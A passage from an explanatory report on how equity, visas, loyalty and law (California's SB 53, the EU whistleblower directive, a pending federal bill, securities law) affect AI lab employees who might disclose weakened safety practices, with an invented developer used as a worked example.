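The prospect of a stock listing strengthens this incentive, which then weakens once employees can sell their shares on the market. Before Anthropic's listing, Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reported market estimates valuing the company at up to about $2 trillion, so staff had a strong reason to avoid trouble until they could sell. Now that the shares trade publicly, employees who are free to sell no longer need the company to arrange a buyer. OpenAI's staff are in a weaker position because Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

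Foreign employees who disclose changes may risk their right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. An accusation of leaking from their last employer could make it harder to find a sponsor in that time.

The job market is also small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of their researchers have known each other for years. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that three of the six members of one British mathematics olympiad team later worked for AI labs. California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can usually join a rival, but the rival may not want to hire someone known for disclosing an employer's business. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, other employees could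 conclude that disclosure would put their jobs at risk, whatever the true reason for the firings.

Some people find work outside the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026 and then warned publicly about the race to build AI smarter than any human.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up shares to resign from Anthropic, shortly before Amodei's first essay on pacing. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

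Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports Coxon saying that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, so Coxon left two months too early to receive any. Mint and Globes repeat the interview but do not independently confirm his account. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in the industry, although he criticised OpenAI as sharply as he did Anthropic.

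Giving up the stock made Coxon more believable, since nobody could accuse him of calling Anthropic's models powerful to promote its shares. But he did not disclose a change in safety practice. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would have to "cut corners" later. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he believes he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

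His case is therefore weak evidence about whether equity deters disclosure. It shows that one person was willing to lose some shares, after four months, to state an opinion. A colleague with five years of stock and knowledge of a skipped test would have much more to lose. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. We would expect this if equity delays departures, but people may also need years to become worried enough to leave.

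Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. At least at Anthropic, a senior employee can evidently voice alarm about AI in general and keep his job.

Coxon met more hostility outside the company, where supporters of faster AI development called his exit part of a coordinated plot to win regulations favouring the biggest companies. According to Hindustan Times, he says he decided alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. Seeking such advice would be wise for an employee who wants to disclose something, but critics may treat it as proof of a campaign.

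### When the change is legal

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and a company that weakens a voluntary safeguard has often done nothing unlawful. Suppose a Larkfield engineer learns that the company released a model although the filter fell short of the standard in its framework. That engineer can report a broken promise, which California now treats as a violation of law if the developer is large enough. Suppose another engineer learns that Larkfield tested the model for only an afternoon. This may be more alarming, but the engineer has no broken promise to report because Larkfield never committed to a number of hours.

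Neither engineer is likely to know for certain whether the law would protect her if she disclosed a change. That could depend on how a court reads a phrase such as "as appropriate", and she would have to pay for legal advice that would still be uncertain. It also depends on whom she tells, because the right to approach a regulator does not usually include a right to approach a journalist. When OpenAI defended its whistleblower policy in August 2024, it referred to employees' rights to raise issues with government agencies.

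### Loyalty and doubt

Many employees also stay quiet because they believe in the company. Coxon wrote in his resignation thread (carried in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*) that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but feel they must build the technology themselves because they think nobody else will act responsibly. For someone who believes this, exposing a weakness at Anthropic could help a more careless competitor. Coxon told Mills that such worries about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive, but OpenAI's competitor clause gives them some basis.

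Employees may also doubt what they have seen. Homewood and colleagues write that staff with limited visibility cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. The engineer who sees a low-budget team attack Larkfield's filter for an afternoon may not know that another team spent a month attacking it in the spring. If she goes public and is wrong, she will have harmed colleagues she respects and her own reputation.

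Other employees expect that disclosure would change nothing. Coxon urged researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that "it's happening anyway". Disclosure did work with OpenAI's exit agreements, where the company backed down six days after the first report. But that story was easy to follow, had signed documents to support it, and concerned a practice that few people wanted to defend. A shortened safety test is harder to explain, and the company can reply that the new test is more efficient.

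Nobody knows how much employees censor themselves, because silence leaves no record. Coxon, who had worked at two of the companies, claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their public statements and voice their fears in private, but this is only his impression. Staff might hold back even from an independent reviewer, but Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Some employees who seem content may therefore have concerns they would share if asked by someone they felt safe telling.

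### Ways of speaking out

An employee who decides to act still has to choose how. The safer methods generally tell outsiders less.

| Form | What outsiders learn | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Nothing, unless someone later makes it public | A stalled career or dismissal |
| Resignation statement | Usually a general judgement of the company | Lost salary and unvested shares |
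| Leak | Specific facts, sometimes with documents | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company finds the source |
| Collective letter | Concerns that several people share | Smaller for each signatory, especially an anonymous one |

Objecting internally is the quickest way to fix a mistake, since the people who hear the objection can restore the test the same day. It also lets the employee find out whether she has misunderstood. But if managers made the change on purpose, they now know she objected and may suspect her if the story leaks.

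Resignation statements attract attention but seldom contain much that readers can check. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's team on long-term risks, left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", CNBC reports. Leike was in a position to know, but readers could not tell from his statement which processes had suffered.

Leaks can supply those details. The documents Vox obtained let readers compare OpenAI's apology with its executives' signatures. But leaking is rare because it is dangerous. In 2018, Christopher Wylie exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

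Former employees have also used the courts. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). A brief can be more detailed than a post on X, and signing as a group spreads the risk, but they could do this only because Musk had already sued.

### Two open letters

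Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June 2024. Six of them did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that concerned them. They asked AI companies for four things:

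1. Companies should not use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as this protects trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

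OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request in its May memo. Granting the fourth would require the most of an employer, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and might be wrong. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one existed, so a company could have made public disclosures much rarer by creating one, as the second request proposed.

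The letter contained few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying press coverage, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter. According to him, some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly, which the company denied at the time. Platformer suggests that the signatories' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, but readers could not tell whether the signatories were held back by their agreements or lacked evidence.

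Employers endorsed the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", so signing it took much less courage than it took the 2024 signatories to ask companies to give up power over their own staff. A company that endorses slower development across the industry gives up none of that power, and its employees can agree in public without revealing anything about its safeguards. The 2026 signatures may be good evidence that staff want a slower pace, but they are very weak evidence that the same people would feel free to report a skipped test.

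## How far do reporting channels, legal protection and rewards help employees?

An employee who sees her company weaken a safeguard can tell the company, a government body or a reporter. Since January 2026, California has given her fairly good protection if she reports internally or to the government that the company broke its own safety framework. She has much less protection if the change was lawful or if she goes to the press, and California's AI law offers her no reward.

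### One report, three routes

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, releases a model whose pathogen filter stops 96% of dangerous requests, although the company's framework requires 99%. An engineer who tested the filter wants to report this. Her protection under California's SB 53 depends on whom she tells.

| Route | Who learns her name | Who must act | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
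| Larkfield's anonymous channel | Officially nobody | Larkfield must update her monthly and inform its officers and directors quarterly | Ban on retaliation |
| California's attorney general | The attorney general's office, if she gives her name | Nobody, though the office can sue Larkfield | Ban on retaliation |
| A newspaper | The reporter, if she gives her name | Nobody | None |

If only four people saw the 96% result, Larkfield's managers could probably guess who used the anonymous channel. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously. The engineer would at least learn from the monthly updates whether anyone was investigating. If her report accused a director, Larkfield would not have to show it to that director.

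The engineer may use the channel if she believes in good faith that Larkfield broke the law, but the act bans retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. Larkfield might therefore be able to punish her for an honest but mistaken report based on weak evidence.

If she goes to the attorney general, her report is exempt from the state's public records law. The office may still pass it to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not require the office to keep her identity confidential. The office could sue Larkfield because the release broke the framework. If she had reported a danger that involved no violation, it is unclear what the office could do.

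SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent. If the engineer went to the press, Larkfield could fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and perhaps sue her. Still, press coverage may get the fastest result, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

### What the companies promise

Some developers had reporting channels before California required them. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the executive responsible for the policy. It also promised to protect staff who reported from retaliation and to create a channel to the board for reports about that executive. Its promise about non-disparagement terms also covers former employees.

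OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024. Employees can use the policy to question how OpenAI carries out the framework as well as to report violations, so an engineer could complain that a test had become too short even if the framework set no minimum length. OpenAI also has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

Other developers have published less. xAI wrote in its August 2025 framework that staff could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Google DeepMind's governance section does not name anyone staff could take a concern to, though the company may have unpublished internal rules.

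SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel and quarterly reports to directors, and a company cannot revise these requirements as it can its own promises. The act does not mention former employees, so they depend more on company promises.

### Whom California protects

California's general whistleblower law lets any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated SB 53 report it to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 added protection for "covered employees", who may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

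The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. Until a court interprets the definition, many employees won't know whether it includes them.

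SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors and outside evaluators, although companies often hire them to attack their models. The law would not protect the specialists Larkfield hires to test its filter if they reported that they had only an afternoon to do it.

The protection is otherwise fairly strong. A developer may not use a confidentiality agreement or any other contract to stop a covered employee from making these reports. If Larkfield fires the engineer, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. Larkfield must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, which could matter a great deal to a foreign worker with 60 days to find a new sponsor. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the cost of a lawsuit, including damages and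 the employee's legal fees, is a more serious deterrent.

A recent case illustrates how hard it is to prove retaliation without such rules. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rules on proof would probably not have helped her, because concerns about child safety seldom involve a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

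### Three changes at Larkfield

SB 53's protection varies with the kind of change an employee reports:

| What Larkfield did | Engineer on the safety team | Engineer on another team |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its framework and published nothing for over 30 days | Protected if the change was material | Protected if the change was material |
| Released a model that fell short of its framework | Protected | Protected |
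| Lawfully weakened a safeguard | Protected only if she has reasonable cause to see a danger of catastrophe | Not protected |

The law gives Larkfield 30 days to publish a material change, so an engineer who reports an unpublished change on the tenth day may be doing so before Larkfield has broken the law. She could argue that Larkfield was already violating its published framework by applying a different rule. She would need only reasonable cause to believe that the change was material.

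Only companies that qualify as large developers violate the act when they break their own frameworks. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI thought OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify. Other companies have since trained bigger models, so more companies probably qualify now.

Employees have the least protection when they report a lawful weakening of safety practices. For example, Larkfield broke no promise in its framework when it cut its attackers' time from two weeks to an afternoon. To be protected for reporting this, an engineer on the safety team would need reasonable cause to believe that the cut created a specific danger of a catastrophe, such as one that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. She might have reasonable cause if the attackers were testing a pathogen filter, since the act covers expert-level help with biological weapons. She would not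 if the filter blocked help with cyberattacks, because the act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

A company that lawfully weakens a safety commitment can still commit a reportable violation by misdescribing the change. If Larkfield's system card claimed that specialists had attacked the filter "extensively", any employee who knew they had spent only an afternoon on it could report the claim as misleading.

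### Protection in the European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and former staff. The Institute for Law & AI says the directive also protects family members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to reports about breaches of the EU AI Act, and the AI Office has its own channel for these reports.

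The directive also protects European workers who go public, including to the press, if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, usually three months, or if the worker reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger. Weakening a safety commitment in a way that is lawful in California might also be a reportable breach in Europe, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and publishing a lower standard does not satisfy that duty.

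However, the directive works through the national laws of EU members. An engineer at Larkfield's Paris office could rely on it, but one in San Francisco probably could not. Google DeepMind's headquarters in London is also outside the EU.

### The stalled federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring employees to estimate a death toll. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

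Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because private-sector protections mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. The bill would make the employee's claim to protection much stronger. It might help less if an employee reported a shortened test, because the company could argue that the test only left it less certain about the risk and that no specific danger existed.

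Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover former employees and independent contractors, and would give people six years to file a claim. It offers no rewards. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

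Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* attributes the failure to disputes about Iran and overall funding, not AI. In mid-November, Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine predicting that Congress would settle the defence bill and the military budget "at the same time".

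The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If the override included SB 53's duties, employees in California would have fewer state violations to report.

### Protection through securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company's shares began trading in November 2026.

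This helps with safety commitments only if the company has misled investors. If Larkfield were listed and told shareholders that specialists attack every model for two weeks, an engineer who knew that they had spent only an afternoon on one could report a possible fraud.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people who give the SEC information about securities violations, including at private companies such as OpenAI. Whistleblowers can submit tips anonymously through a lawyer and receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the sanctions exceed $1 million.

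### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

There are too few whistleblowers at AI companies to study statistically, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from elsewhere. Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 people from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used press reports, interviews and academic sources to fill in 58 data fields.

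| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43% to 57% |

Some figures are ranges because information is missing. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation, and as many as 20 may have. Retaliation was usually harassment or dismissal, but four people received death threats. The motives overlap, and at least a third of them also seemed to bear a grudge.

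Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually told an outsider. Many may have gone outside because nobody acted on their internal report, though the figures alone don't show that. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report.

The lists favour famous cases. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. Cases involving retaliation are more newsworthy, so the retaliation rate of 57% to 67% may be too high for whistleblowers in general. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 people had been chosen at random and 17 had suffered retaliation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73%.

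The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out people who kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs and people whose reports everyone ignored. The study therefore cannot show how often reporting works, or how many more people would report if they had protection. It also covers no frontier AI companies, where people often worry about conduct that is still legal.

The finding about moral motives may be more reliable. Beri and Baker tried to account for people's tendency to describe their own motives flatteringly. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. Half of the 26 participants reported stress-related health problems.

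### How large would a reward have to be?

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure does not show that money matters little. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, partly because Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report.

California could not pay large rewards under its present penalties. If it paid 10% to 30% of a fine, as the SEC does, a $1 million fine would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

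A whistleblower also can't be sure that her report will lead to a fine. Let *F* be the fine, *r* her share of it, *p* the chance that her report leads to it, and *L* the loss she expects. The reward covers her loss if:

*r* × *p* × *F* ≥ *L*, so *F* ≥ *L* ÷ (*r* × *p*)

If she has a 20% chance of receiving 20% of the fine, the fine must be at least $50 million to cover an expected loss of $2 million. Even if she has only a 5% chance of losing $3 million in shares, an expected loss of $150,000, the fine must be at least $3.75 million. SB 53 allows a separate penalty for each violation, but Larkfield would have to receive at least four maximum penalties to reach that amount.

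Much larger fines would change the result:

| Fine | Reward of 10% to 30% | Expected value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53's maximum for one violation) | $100,000 to $300,000 | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| $60 million (3% of Larkfield's $2 billion turnover, as under EU law) | $6 million to $18 million | $1.2 million to $3.6 million |
| $90 million (90 days at $1 million a day, the maximum in the Great American AI Act draft) | $9 million to $27 million | $1.8 million to $5.4 million |

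The last two rows are hypothetical, because the EU does not pay whistleblowers a share of fines under the AI Act and the American draft is not law. A 20% chance is high for an ordinary tip, since the SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An engineer with test records would have a much better case than most.

### Objections to paying

Rewards may encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that useless tips do little harm if the authorities reject them. But if the authorities fined innocent companies too often, obeying the rules might no longer seem worthwhile. Avoiding such mistakes takes enough skilled staff, and critics say the SEC has too few, with about 30 to 50 people to sort its tips.

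Rewards might also weaken moral motives, if people who would have reported out of duty come to see reporting as a transaction. The experimental evidence on this is mixed. Either way, a reward could make it possible for an engineer with a moral motive to report and still pay her rent.

A large reward could lead an employee to bypass the company's own channel, where managers might fix the problem the same day, or to delay reporting while a daily fine grows. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by paying more to people who report early or who try the internal channel first. Beri and Baker add that companies facing very generous rewards might resist other rules, such as audits, and suggest introducing rewards gradually.

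Rewards also give employees no incentive to report lawful weakenings of commitments, because the reward is a share of a fine and a lawful change brings no fine. They might give developers another reason to write vaguer frameworks. A public advice service, which Beri and Baker also propose, could be more useful to an employee who has seen a worrying but legal change. It would help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report. If the service were confidential and free, the engineer could get advice before risking her job.
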